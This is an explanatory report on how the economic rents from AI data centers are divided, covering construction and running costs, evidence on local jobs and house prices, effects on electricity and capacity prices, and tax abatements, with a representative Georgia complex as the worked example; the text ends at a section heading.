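# How the Rents from AI Infrastructure Are Shared with Host Communities and the Public

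## What is an economic rent, and who earns it from AI infrastructure?

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling to run them. Companies have used data centers for decades to store records and run websites. Demand for artificial intelligence (AI) has led them to build much larger ones, with specialised chips for training AI models and responding to users' requests. The largest cost tens of billions of dollars each.

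A data center's host community is the town, county or school district where it stands. The community gets some jobs, some tax, and sometimes money that the developer has promised by contract. Most of any profit goes to companies and shareholders elsewhere, and politicians, campaigners and a few of the AI companies have proposed ways to spread it more widely. How much can be shared depends on the project's economic rent, an idea economists developed for land, mines and oil. Rent is the income left over after the project has been paid for. A government can take this surplus and still leave investors enough reason to invest, but if it takes more, the next project may go elsewhere.

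### Rent, quasi-rent and normal return

An economic rent is income beyond what is needed to keep an asset or business in its present use, including all costs and a normal return on capital. It has little to do with what a tenant pays a landlord. The Crawford School (2025), at the Australian National University, gives the example of the only café on an island. The café is worth keeping open only if sales cover the cost of making the coffee and a normal return for the owner. If the owner uses the monopoly to add a dollar to the price of every cup, the extra dollar is rent, because it rewards no extra effort and the café would have stayed open without it. Competition from a second café would probably eliminate the extra dollar.

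The normal return is the lowest return that would have persuaded investors to put up the money, given the risk. As a formula:

rent = revenue − running costs − depreciation − normal return on capital

Depreciation is the value an asset loses each year as it wears out or goes out of date.

A quasi-rent is income above running costs on an asset already built. It resembles rent because the owner would keep the asset running for less, but it may only be paying back the investment. Once a data center is built, the construction money has been spent, and the owner will run it as long as revenue exceeds the cost of power, repairs and staff. A tax that took most of the difference would not close the data center, but it would discourage anyone from building another.

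The normal return is the hardest of the formula's four terms to define. *Distinguishing between “normal” and “excess” returns for tax policy* (2019) notes that it has no clear definition. Analysts often equate it with the yield on a ten-year government bond, while many commentators think it should include a premium for risk. The choice matters little for a safe asset, but it can determine whether a data center whose chips may be obsolete in five years earns any rent at all.

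### What a campus consists of

*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) describes a data center as "a factory for computation". Its physical parts are land, a building, a grid connection, cooling equipment, chips, servers, and cabling. More than half of construction costs (53%) go to the electrical and mechanical equipment that supports the computers.

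These parts age at very different speeds. According to Arpu, a newsletter, the shell and grid connection can last 20 years, the cooling loops, electrical distribution and backup generators 10 to 15, and the chips four to five. In their accounts, companies assume the chips last a little longer. Alphabet, Google's parent, generally assumes six years for its servers and networking equipment and seven to 40 for its data centers.

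Most estimates put the cost of a large AI data center campus near $40 billion per gigawatt. A gigawatt is roughly the average power use of 850,000 American households. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026) estimates $41 billion, about two-thirds for computing equipment and one-third for the building and its power supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates $44 billion, including $30 billion for the equipment. Foxconn, which assembles servers, expects a campus filled with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The estimates differ partly because Van Nieuwerburgh counts all the power a campus draws, while Epoch counts only the power that reaches the computers.

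Running costs are small by comparison. 金融界's *图解｜建造并运营一座数据中心有多“烧钱”？* (2026), a Chinese chart based on Epoch AI's data, gives the annual costs of a modelled one-gigawatt campus typical of those owned by large US cloud companies: $594 million for energy, $143 million for taxes, $120 million for maintenance, $40 million for staff and $6 million for water. The total is about $0.9 billion a year, but higher electricity prices would raise it. Epoch assumes 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and computers running at 71% of capacity, whereas the analyst Stacy Rasgon, quoted in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, assumes 15 cents and gets a power bill of $1.3 billion.

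### A one-gigawatt example

An illustrative campus costs $40 billion. Of this, $26 billion buys chips that last five years, and $14 billion buys the building and power supply, which last twenty. Running costs are $1.5 billion a year, and investors require a 10% return.

| Item | Calculation | $ billion a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running costs | assumed | 1.5 |
| Depreciation, chips | 26 ÷ 5 | 5.2 |
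| Depreciation, building and power | 14 ÷ 20 | 0.7 |
| Normal return | 10% of 40 | 4.0 |
| Revenue needed before there is any rent | | 11.4 |

Suppose the campus brings in $10 billion a year. After running costs, $8.5 billion remains as quasi-rent, but after capital costs as well, the rent is minus $1.4 billion. The owner will keep the campus open because closing it would forfeit the $8.5 billion, but investors who had foreseen this would have put their money elsewhere. A county official looking only at the cash could easily mistake it for a windfall.

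The $11.4 billion of revenue the campus needs depends on the table's assumptions. It rises to $14.9 billion if the chips last three years and falls to $9.9 billion if they last seven, in which case the campus's $10 billion of revenue includes about $0.1 billion of rent. With a bond-like 5% return instead of 10%, the campus needs $9.4 billion. The table also overstates the cost of capital in later years, because it charges the 10% on the full $40 billion every year even though the owner recovers part of that capital as the chips depreciate. Epoch's method spreads the cost evenly over each asset's life, much as a mortgage does. Applied here, it gives $10.0 billion, so the campus breaks even and earns no rent. Epoch's own model assumes cheaper power and a lower required return and gives $8.5 billion, or about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts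 seven.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity brings in $40 billion a year. *Adding It Up* (Collins 2026) compares that figure with prices that data center builders have disclosed and finds that it matches deals lasting three to six months. Contracts of five years or more bring in roughly $10 billion to $20 billion a year. The example campus earns no rent at the bottom of that range and around $8 billion a year at the top. At the short-term price it would repay its entire cost in about a year, but such a price reflects a shortage and lasts until enough new campuses open.

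### How much the companies are spending

Data centers are opening as fast as builders can complete them. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. These totals include non-AI spending, such as equipment for Amazon's retail business. Van Nieuwerburgh adds Oracle and expects the five companies to spend more than $800 billion, which would exceed the cash their operations generate for the first time.

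The strain shows in free cash flow, the money left after a company has paid for its operations and investments. Amazon (2026) reported free cash flow of negative $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September, down from $14.8 billion a year before. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow, and that it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Investors reacted by selling Alphabet's shares, which fell almost 13% in a day, their worst ever, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Microsoft's free cash flow was still positive, at $18.6 billion. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) cites a forecast by the rating agency S&P, which expects six of the largest builders to have negative free cash flow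 in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by about 2029.

None of this shows whether there is rent, because a company that pays for a campus up front and collects revenue for years afterwards will have negative cash flow at first even if the project turns out very well. The spending does matter for how long any rent lasts. Van Nieuwerburgh cites recent research in which competition for future rents leads to exceptionally large investment. Companies competing for the same rents can spend much of their value on building.

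### Who may hold the rent

Nvidia, whose chips fill most AI data centers, is the clearest candidate for earning economic rent. In the quarter ended October 25, 2026, it reported operating income of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, a margin of 67%. Other companies manufacture its chips, so it owns little plant and equipment, and a normal return on those assets would account for only a small part of the profit. Some of the rest repays years of research, and investors in failed chip designers would say that the winners' profits have to cover the losers' losses. Even so, Nvidia would very likely have entered the business for half the profit.

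Competition has begun to put pressure on that margin. Nvidia expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Google has started selling its own AI chips to outside customers, and Amazon plans to do the same by the end of 2027. Rasgon estimates that if builders bought custom chips on which the supplier earned a margin of about 50%, the same capital would pay for nearly 19% more racks of servers. The savings would go to the chip buyers instead of the chip designer, and perhaps on to the buyers' customers.

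Rasgon estimates that the companies that manufacture the chips receive only 2.5–3% of a campus's capital cost, or $1.1 billion per gigawatt, and about one percentage point more if they also make the central processors. A manufacturer with hardly any rivals at the leading edge could probably charge more, so the split with Nvidia may depend as much on bargaining as on cost. A handful of companies supply the fast memory that AI chips need, and in a shortage they can charge far more than it costs to make. Because memory factories are expensive and slow to build, much of that income is a quasi-rent on plants the companies committed to years earlier. New plants eventually bring the price down.

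Cloud companies, which sell computing as a service, can report high operating margins without earning any economic rent, because operating income does not subtract the normal return on capital. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, earned $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter, a margin of 39%. Google Cloud earned $11.12 billion on $30.71 billion, or 36%, compared with earnings of $3.59 billion a year before, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The example campus, at its break-even revenue of $11.4 billion, would earn no rent but would still report operating income of $4.0 billion, a margin of 35%. The comparison is loose, since AWS and Google Cloud also sell software and run older equipment, but it shows that a margin in the high thirties can be ordinary for a business with this much capital.

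Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." While that holds, cloud companies can collect a scarcity rent on capacity they finished early. But they have several strong competitors, all of which are expanding.

Companies that develop AI models buy much of this computing, and what they earn on it is harder to judge. Meta has told investors that its model, Muse, takes a great deal of computing to run and needs large gains in efficiency and more revenue before it turns a profit. OpenAI and Anthropic are nearing stock market listings that may value them in the trillions of dollars. When a company is valued far above the money invested in it, investors are betting on future rent. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, notes that technology companies tend to reinvest their profits, so any rent would reach shareholders as a higher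 share price long before they received it as cash. The bet could fail if customers can switch easily between models, because they would then not pay much above cost. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects six to eight comparable leading models to coexist within two or three years, with most businesses using several at once, as 鲍 (2026) reports in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Jassy would gain from that outcome, since Amazon sells access to several companies' models.

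Land with a ready grid connection is the only source of rent located in the host community. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, observes that power generation accounts for only about 7% of a data center's cost, so a builder might pay double to get it sooner. In the one-gigawatt example, doubling the cost of generation would add $2.8 billion. A finished campus standing idle loses about $0.8 billion a month in depreciation and required return, so the builder would recover the extra cost if power arrived three and a half months earlier. An owner whose site can connect now, when others must wait years, can charge for the time saved. Current land prices reflect little of this value. Land accounts for just $13 million of the $8.5 billion annual cost in Epoch's model, although Alvarez and colleagues note that prices are much higher in established markets such as Chicago, Phoenix and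 Virginia than in Iowa or Indiana. New transmission lines and on-site generators would reduce the premium.

Across much of the United States, regulators set a utility's prices so that it earns an allowed return on its investments, and a new data center gives it reason to invest more. If the allowed return exceeds what its investors would have accepted, the excess is rent. Competition does not remove this rent because the utility usually has no competitor. Independent power producers, which sell at market prices, can earn more during a shortage and less once competitors build more plants.

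Users may gain more than anyone. A lawyer who would pay $200 a month for an AI service but pays $20 is $180 a month better off. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, and it doesn't appear in any company's accounts. It grows when competition among suppliers pushes prices down. Amazon, for example, says that customers using its own chips saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter. Consumer surplus is a return to the public that requires no new tax. But users receive it in proportion to how much they use AI, wherever they live, so people living next to a data center get no more of it than anyone else.

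### Why few staff means little sharing

Labour economists have repeatedly found that more profitable companies tend to pay similar workers more. Staff have some bargaining power, and employers who can afford it pay more to keep experienced people. In a car plant or a steelworks, these higher wages pass part of any rent to thousands of local households without government action.

A data center has few workers to share its rent with. In Epoch's model, the staff of a one-gigawatt campus cost $40 million a year, under half of one percent of the total. If the owner doubled every salary, the town would gain $40 million a year, while the campus needs $11.4 billion a year to break even. Rasgon counts only eight to ten people for a 20-gigawatt complex, which is surely too low and hard to reconcile with Epoch's wage bill, but in both estimates labour is close to irrelevant to the economics. Alvarez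 and colleagues also expect fewer permanent jobs than in a factory that cost a similar amount. Construction employs many more people for a few years, and the wider effect on local employment can be measured separately.

The rent that companies share with staff tends to go to engineers and managers at headquarters, in places like Santa Clara and Seattle. A host community that wants part of the rent therefore has to rely on taxes, contracts or ownership.

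### How a data center differs from an oil field

AI has less in common with oil than people often imply when they propose public shares in AI. They make the comparison because Norway and Alaska turned their oil revenue into public funds.

In most countries the state owns the oil underground, and even in the United States, where private landowners can own it, federal and state governments own a great deal. A government that owns oil can charge for it as a seller would, but the public owns no part of a typical data center. A cloud company may own the center outright or lease it from an entity financed by investment funds and lenders. Meta, for example, holds a 20% stake in data center projects in Louisiana and Texas and will lease the buildings once they are ready. A county can bargain with its planning powers, its taxes and sometimes its water, which have value but don't give it ownership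 of the data center.

An oil company cannot move an oil field to a place with better terms, but a data center developer can choose, before construction, among many places with land, power and fiber-optic cable. After construction, the building and grid connection stay where they are, so the host has more bargaining power. Governments with mines and oil fields are tempted to promise low taxes to attract investment, then raise them once it cannot leave. Boadway and Keen (2013), in their study of rent taxes and royalties, call this time consistency problem central to the extractive industries. The chips limit how far a county could raise taxes on a data center. They make up $26 billion of the $40 billion in the example and need replacing every five years or so, and the company can put the new ones in another state.

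A country that sells its oil has less left in the ground, and the usual argument for saving the proceeds in a fund is that they replace one asset with another. Computing doesn't use up a public asset in this way, apart from the water and fuel it consumes. The data center does wear out, but its owner bears that loss and, in the example, must set aside $5.9 billion a year to maintain the site's value. With regular reinvestment the site could operate indefinitely, but without it most of the value would be gone in five years.

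The rent from oil arises at the well and is the difference between the world price of a barrel and the cost of extracting it. *Resource Rents*, written by followers of Henry George, the nineteenth-century reformer who wanted to tax land values, concludes that the public can take this rent without loss of efficiency, because the resource exists no matter who owns it. Rent from AI infrastructure comes mostly from chip designs, software and models. Unlike oil, these are made by people, often far from the data center campus, who would make fewer of them if they expected to keep none of the rent. Only the rent from a well-connected site resembles oil rent, and so far it looks like a small part of the total.

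Data center output is also harder to measure than oil because it has no standard unit. A barrel is a fixed quantity with a published price, so a government can charge by the barrel and check the meter. The industry measures data centers by floor space, racks or electrical capacity, none of which shows how much useful computing they produce. An hour on one chip is worth less each time a faster chip appears, and on Collins's figures the price of a gigawatt-year varies fourfold with the length of the contract. Often the output is never sold. Meta uses most of its computing to improve its own advertising, so a tax collector would have to estimate what Meta might have paid another company for it. Electricity is easy to meter, but it is an input, and an efficient campus gets far more computing from each kilowatt-hour than an old one does.

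## What do host communities gain in jobs, wages and house prices, and what do they pay in power bills?

A data center affects local employment beyond its own payroll. Builders hire crews, suppliers take on staff, and these workers spend some of their wages nearby. Consultants usually estimate the total with an input-output model, a table of how much each industry buys from the others. They use the project's budget to estimate the jobs on site, at suppliers, and at businesses that depend on the workers' spending. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) notes that these totals can be much larger than the count of direct jobs. The industry's trade group, quoted in Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*, says data centers supported 4.7 million American jobs in 2023. By comparison, the industry category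 that includes data centers employs a little over 500,000 people.

Hicks points out in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that input-output models count gross jobs. They count every new position as a job added to the county, but an electrician who leaves a hospital project for a data center adds none unless the hospital's contractor hires a replacement. To find the net gain, a researcher has to estimate how many jobs the county would have had without the data center.

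### Why simple comparisons mislead

Counties with the power, fiber and land that developers look for tend to be growing already. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) covers 93 American counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024. From 2003 to 2007, private employment in these counties grew 13.6%, against 7.8% in counties that never got one. A standard regression comparing counties before and after the opening gives a 15% rise in private employment. Allowing for the earlier growth reduces the estimate to 4.2%.

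The estimates come from comparing each host county with a blend of counties that had no data center, which economists call a synthetic control. The blend was weighted so that its employment had followed the same path as the host county's in earlier years. Six years after the first data center opened, host counties had 4–5% more private jobs than their blends, or about 4,400 more in the median county, and wages were about 3% higher. Straight Arrow and other news outlets reported these gains.

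### The revised estimate

Bahar and Wright have since revised their results in *New evidence on data center employment effects*. They now use about 1,500 facilities and compare places that got data centers with places where companies announced 52 data centers and then canceled them. A developer had judged both groups of places suitable, so they should be alike in power supply, land and recent growth.

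In the decade after a large data center opened, employment rose 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications. These percentages are large because both sectors are small in most counties, and together they imply roughly 100 to 200 more jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change. House prices rose 2–5%, whereas the earlier paper had found a 2% rise that was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

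The old figure of 4,400 jobs covered all private employment, while the new one covers only the sectors closest to data centers. The nearest earlier equivalent is a gain of about 500 jobs in the information sector. The revised summary gives no figure for total employment, but there were already reasons to doubt the 4,400. The median county in the earlier study had two large data centers, and a campus typically employs 50 to 200 people, so the estimate implied 11 to 44 extra jobs for every person on site. Economists studying other industries usually find about two. Total employment also rose more in counties with a single data center (5.8%) than in counties with several (2.5%), the opposite of what we would expect if data centers were the cause.

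The new comparison also has weaknesses. It includes only 52 canceled projects, and the yearly estimates are noisy. Cancellations may also reflect local conditions, such as a shortage of power or well-organised opposition.

Bahar and Wright find that the gains depend on who runs the data center. A hyperscale center belongs to a cloud or AI company that uses it for its own computing, while a colocation center belongs to a landlord who rents space to other companies. Telecommunications employment rose only in counties with hyperscale centers, probably because these centers need fiber contractors and network staff nearby, while colocation tenants mostly keep their staff elsewhere.

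### Evidence from Texas

Hicks took the dates of data center openings in Texas from a state register and compared employment across the state's 254 counties from 2000 to 2024. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in counties that did not gain a data center from the change in counties that did. Each opening added about 195 jobs in non-residential building construction. The estimate for data processing was 153 jobs, but it was so uncertain that Hicks treats it as zero. The wider information sector, which also includes telecommunications, publishing and film, had no net gain.

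Hicks suspects that part of the job growth in data processing is relabelling. Since 2010 that industry has gained 256,000 jobs nationally while wired telecommunications has lost 294,000, and some workers may be doing the same work under a new industry code. Relabelling would not explain Bahar and Wright's results, in which telecommunications jobs also rise. Hicks's uncertain estimate of 153 jobs is near the middle of their range of 100 to 200.

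### Two studies with larger gains

Yue and Zeng, in *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*, compare counties before and after their first data center with similar counties that have none. Employment rose about 0.9% in the first three years and 3.5% in the longer run. Wages rose 1.1% and then 5%, and the number of businesses rose 1% and then 4.7%.

Metropolitan counties got most of the gains, with employment up 4.1% and wages up 5.5%. Jobs and wages barely rose in less populous counties, although Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* mentions a small fall in unemployment. Yue and Zeng's explanation is that a metropolitan county already has the contractors, equipment suppliers and skilled workers that a data center needs. A rural county has to bring many of them in, and they take their wages with them when they leave. Alvarez and colleagues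 object to the study because developers may pick metropolitan counties with good prospects, which would have grown anyway. Bahar and Wright's earlier paper found a different pattern. Information jobs grew in hyperscale counties, which are mostly small, but not in the much larger colocation counties.

Alvarez and colleagues deal with the problem of choice by using a shift-share design, which combines a county characteristic fixed before the boom (the "share") with the growth of data centers elsewhere in the world (the "shift"). Suppose two similar counties are ten and a hundred miles from a junction in the long-distance fiber network. When data center revenue grows fast in China, demand for computing is probably growing everywhere, and the nearer county is better placed to attract new facilities. The researchers use only the growth predicted this way, because the rest might reflect a local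 boom or an energetic county official.

The May 2026 version of the paper covers about 3,100 counties from 1995 to 2020. By 2020, counties with about 2.7 times as much cumulative data center revenue had 3.9% higher total employment, about 29% higher data-processing employment and 6.2% more businesses. Their house prices had risen by an extra 18% of the 1995 level, while prices on average roughly doubled.

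Some of these effects look too large. When the same method compares counties that ever had a data center with those that never did, it gives increases of about 18% in total employment and 77% in house prices. The likely cause is the second "share" in the May version, a county's part of the national urban college population in 1980. Cities with many graduates in 1980 have grown and become more expensive for many reasons besides data centers. When the researchers compared counties only with others in the same state, the employment effect fell to 2.6% and was no longer statistically significant, although most of the house-price effect remained.

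In a revised version, Alvarez and colleagues replace the graduate measure with one based on where terrain made long fiber routes cheap to build and where data centers can connect to those routes. The new measure does not predict how counties were doing before the data center boom, which supports its validity. They still find lasting increases in employment and house prices, as well as higher withdrawals from the public water supply.

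### Why the four studies differ

| Study | Comparison | Jobs | Wages | House prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bahar and Wright, revised | places with canceled projects | 100–200 in a typical county | unchanged | up 2–5% |
| Hicks | other Texas counties | about 195 in building, no clear gain in information | not studied | not studied |
| Yue and Zeng | similar counties without data centers | up 3.5% | up 5% | not reported |
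| Alvarez and colleagues, May version | counties less exposed to global growth | up 3.9% for 2.7 times the revenue | total wages up 5.9% | extra 18% of 1995 level |

Researchers disagree about wages partly because they measured different things. Alvarez and colleagues found that the county's total wages and its number of tax returns both rose 5.9%. More people were earning, but average wages per return did not rise, which fits Bahar and Wright's finding that wages did not change.

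Hicks's second method follows a county for only two years after an opening, which is too short to capture the gains that Yue and Zeng find building up over many years. Yue and Zeng also measure the effect of a county's first data center, after which many counties attract more, while Hicks measures the effect of each one.

The disagreement over total employment matters most. In a county with 100,000 private jobs, a 3.5% rise is 3,500 jobs, many times the number Bahar and Wright now attribute to data centers in the most closely related sectors. The 3.5% estimate depends on how well the researchers matched counties that developers chose with counties they did not, and counties where projects were canceled offer the most direct match. The best-supported estimate is a permanent gain of one or two hundred jobs, though metropolitan areas may gain more.

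All of this evidence comes from data centers much smaller than those now being built. Bahar and Wright put the usual cost of a hyperscale campus at $500 million to $2 billion, compared with $40 billion for a gigawatt AI campus. A bigger campus needs more construction workers, but Hicks found smaller employment effects for more recent openings than for earlier ones.

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

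Most of the construction work comes early. In Alvarez and colleagues' May results, the effect on construction employment was nearly seven times as large over the period to 2010 as over the period to 2020. In an earlier paper, Bahar and Wright found construction employment still 11% higher after six years, or about 700 jobs in the median county. They attribute this to companies building campuses in phases, since about half of the counties got more than one large facility. In a county with one campus and no second phase, the work would probably end when the building opens.

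A data center's permanent staff may number fewer than 100, according to Georgia Tech. Straight Arrow reports that De Soto, Kansas, a town of 7,000, expects 150 to 200 jobs from data centers. Wright told the outlet that many of the jobs, especially in rural areas, go to specialists from elsewhere: "They're not hiring the local electricians to run them." In nighttime satellite images, Wright and Bahar see a bright new dot where the data center stands and little change around it, whereas the area around a large factory tends to light up over time. Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026), in *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity*, likewise conclude that the usual deal brings short-term construction work and revenue but little lasting local benefit.

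### How a data center can lower or raise power bills

A utility has to recover the cost of its wires, substations and power plants however much electricity it sells. Suppose these fixed costs are $600 million a year, and the utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year that each cost 4 cents to generate. It must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour on average. A 230-megawatt data center running around the clock adds 2 billion kilowatt-hours of sales a year. If serving it adds $120 million a year to the fixed costs, the average price stays at 10 cents. If serving it adds $60 million, the price falls to 9.5 cents. If serving it adds $180 million, because the grid is full and the utility has to build more capacity, the price rises to 10.5 cents.

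Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, find that the first outcome was the usual one between 2015 and 2024. For every 10% increase in a state's data center capacity, average residential electricity prices fell about 0.4%. To isolate the effect of data centers, they used the miles of interstate highway that federal planners had mapped in each state in 1947. Fiber cables tend to follow the highways and data centers are built near fiber, but the planners did not choose routes based on future electricity prices.

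The three researchers calculate that data centers cut the average household's rates by 6% between 2019 and 2024. Their estimate from those years alone is half as large, which would make the cut about 3%. A simple comparison of the same states over time shows almost no effect. Highway mileage is a rough guide to where data centers go. Doubling data center capacity could plausibly lower prices by anywhere from 1.4% to 12.1%. Two of the researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund.

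Studies of smaller areas instead find some increases in electricity prices. Yue and Zeng found that retail prices rose about 5% after a data center opened in counties where the utility's territory was local enough to isolate the effect. In Alvarez and colleagues' May results, prices were 0.9% higher where data center revenue was 2.7 times higher, but that effect disappeared when they compared counties within the same state. In their revised results, higher prices appear only in later years.

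The timing fits Watten and colleagues' warning that shortages could reverse their result. Manufacturers have long backlogs for gas turbines and transformers, so new capacity now costs more than it did for most of the study period. Watten and colleagues also warn that if utilities build for data centers that never arrive, the remaining customers will have to cover the cost.

### The price of scarce generating capacity

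Grid operators call on the cheapest available power plants first, and the most expensive plant running sets the wholesale price for all of them. In *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) simulated which plants would have run each hour without data centers. They estimate that data centers raised wholesale prices by 2–6% on average nationwide. In the region that includes northern Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centers in the country, the increase was about $5 per megawatt-hour. If utilities passed all of it on, a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $50 more. In Texas, which has the second-largest concentration, the increase was under $1, probably because developers there have built a lot of new supply.

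From 2021 to September 2025, wholesale buyers paid generators $34.4 billion more because of data centers. Producing the extra power cost $21.8 billion, and the other $12.6 billion was quasi-rent. About $7.0 billion of that arose in areas where regulated utilities own the plants, and regulators there should eventually return it to customers. The remaining $5.6 billion went to generators in areas with competitive markets, who can keep it.

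The simulation holds the set of power plants fixed and leaves out the cost of wires, so it does not capture the savings that Watten and colleagues describe. Both studies could be right about the years they share. For 2028, Kay and colleagues project wholesale prices about 20% higher than without data centers in a moderate scenario, and 50% higher if companies build every data center they have proposed and run them all at full power.

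The sharpest increase has been in the price of capacity, the payment that generators receive for promising to be available when demand peaks. PJM (2026), which runs the grid for 67 million people from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, sets this price by auction. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, trace it from year to year:

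| Year of supply, from June | Price per megawatt per day |
| --- | --- |
| 2024–25 | $28.92 |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 |

A price cap held down the last three auction prices. The total cost of capacity rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in the first year of the increase, according to Bahar and Wright, and the total in the July 2026 auction was $16.4 billion. A household that draws three kilowatts at the peak accounts for about $32 of capacity a year at the 2024 price and $356 at the latest price. Many customers will pay less because some utilities own their plants or have long-term contracts.

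BTW Media reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the latest capacity auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers, and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion from the last four auctions. Much of this is for data centers that do not exist yet, because PJM buys capacity for the demand it forecasts. Utility Dive reports that these unbuilt data centers accounted for $6.2 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction.

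High prices have so far drawn in few new power plants. Only 525 of the 138,318 megawatts secured in the July auction came from new plants and upgrades, so nearly all of the money went to existing plants. The auction also left PJM 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability target. Lahvis and colleagues blame the shortage of new plants on slow permits, scarce equipment, doubts about how much data center demand will materialise, and a price that lasts only one year while a power plant takes decades to pay off.

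Average electricity bills in New Jersey, which buys its power on PJM's markets, rose 17–20% in 2025, partly because of capacity prices. The latest capacity price is the same across the whole PJM region, so a county that rejects a data center pays the same price as one that accepts it.

### Who gains and who loses within a county

The landowner gains first. A farmer who sells several hundred acres beside a high-voltage line keeps the money even if the data center turns out to be a bad investment.

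Homeowners gain on average. A 2–5% rise in house prices adds $6,000 to $15,000 to the value of a $300,000 house, though the owner gets the money only by selling the house or borrowing against it. Houses close enough to hear the cooling fans may lose value, which would not show up in a county average.

Straight Arrow reports that Bahar and Wright's research suggested rents could rise 2–5% during construction, when crews from outside the area need housing. For a household paying $1,200 a month, that would add $288 to $720 a year. If wages do not rise, as the revised results suggest, the household would have no extra pay to cover the increase.

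Construction workers benefit while projects are being built, especially those who live near enough to work on several in turn. Local firms that compete for the same electricians have to pay more or wait.

Any rise in power bills reaches almost everyone, and it takes a larger share of income from poorer households. Businesses that use a lot of power have more to lose. One energy executive, quoted by Utility Dive, expects the monthly capacity charge for a 10-megawatt industrial customer in the PJM region to rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028. If a factory cuts jobs because of its power bill, the loss could cancel out much of what a data center adds, and the factory might be in a county with no data center.

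## How much tax does a data center pay once the tax breaks are counted?

A data center that adds only one or two hundred permanent jobs can still generate a lot of tax revenue for its host community. In the United States, local governments charge property tax on the land and buildings, and in many states on the equipment inside. States and localities also charge sales tax, which can apply to building materials, servers and electricity. The owner may also owe federal corporate income tax, but the host community has no claim on that money.

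### Equipment makes up most of the bill

In *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, Justice and Shepherd (2025) of the University of Georgia combined four projects near Atlanta into one representative complex of three buildings. The land is worth $26 million, the buildings $452 million, and the servers and other electrical equipment $1.81 billion, or 79% of the total. Georgia taxes property on 40% of its market value, and the local rate averaged 3.68%, so the complex would owe $33.6 million a year in property tax. Local abatements cut that by 17.3%, to $27.8 million.

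The property tax bill falls as the equipment ages. In *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, written for the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, Walczak (2026) expects the most advanced data centers to move servers to less demanding work within three years. The servers last another two or three years there but are worth little. If the Atlanta equipment lost a fifth of its purchase price each year, the tax on it would fall from $26.6 million in the first year to $5.3 million in the fifth, while the tax on land and buildings would stay at about $7 million. If the owner replaced a fifth of the equipment every year, the total property tax bill would fall more slowly and settle at about $23 million.

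Georgia also exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on computer equipment and some building materials. The state rate is 4%, and estimates in *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 410* (Griffin and Dunn, 2026) imply that local rates add about 3.5 percentage points. Without the exemption, sales tax on the first set of equipment would be $135 million at those rates, several times the annual property tax.

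| Representative Atlanta complex, $ million | Owed without tax breaks | Paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Property tax, first year | 34 | 28 |
| Sales tax on first equipment | 135 | 0 |
| Property tax, typical later year | 23 | 19 |
| Sales tax on replacements, each later year | 27 | 0 |
| All of these over ten years | 630 | 208 |

On this rough calculation, the complex pays about a third of what it would owe without the breaks. The table leaves out taxes on electricity, building materials and workers' spending, and assumes the abatement stays at 17.3% for all ten years.

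Georgia's exemption covers local as well as state sales tax. About $63 million of the $135 million would have gone to local governments, more than two years of the complex's property tax. Christopher Kimm, an executive at the data center operator Equinix, describes the exemption as a shift from state sales tax to local property tax, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026), but that is only partly true in Georgia because local governments lose sales tax too.

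AI campuses may pay proportionately less tax. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt campus, annual taxes are about 0.3% of what the campus cost to build, while the Atlanta complex pays 1.2% of its value in its first year.

### What Georgia got for its exemption

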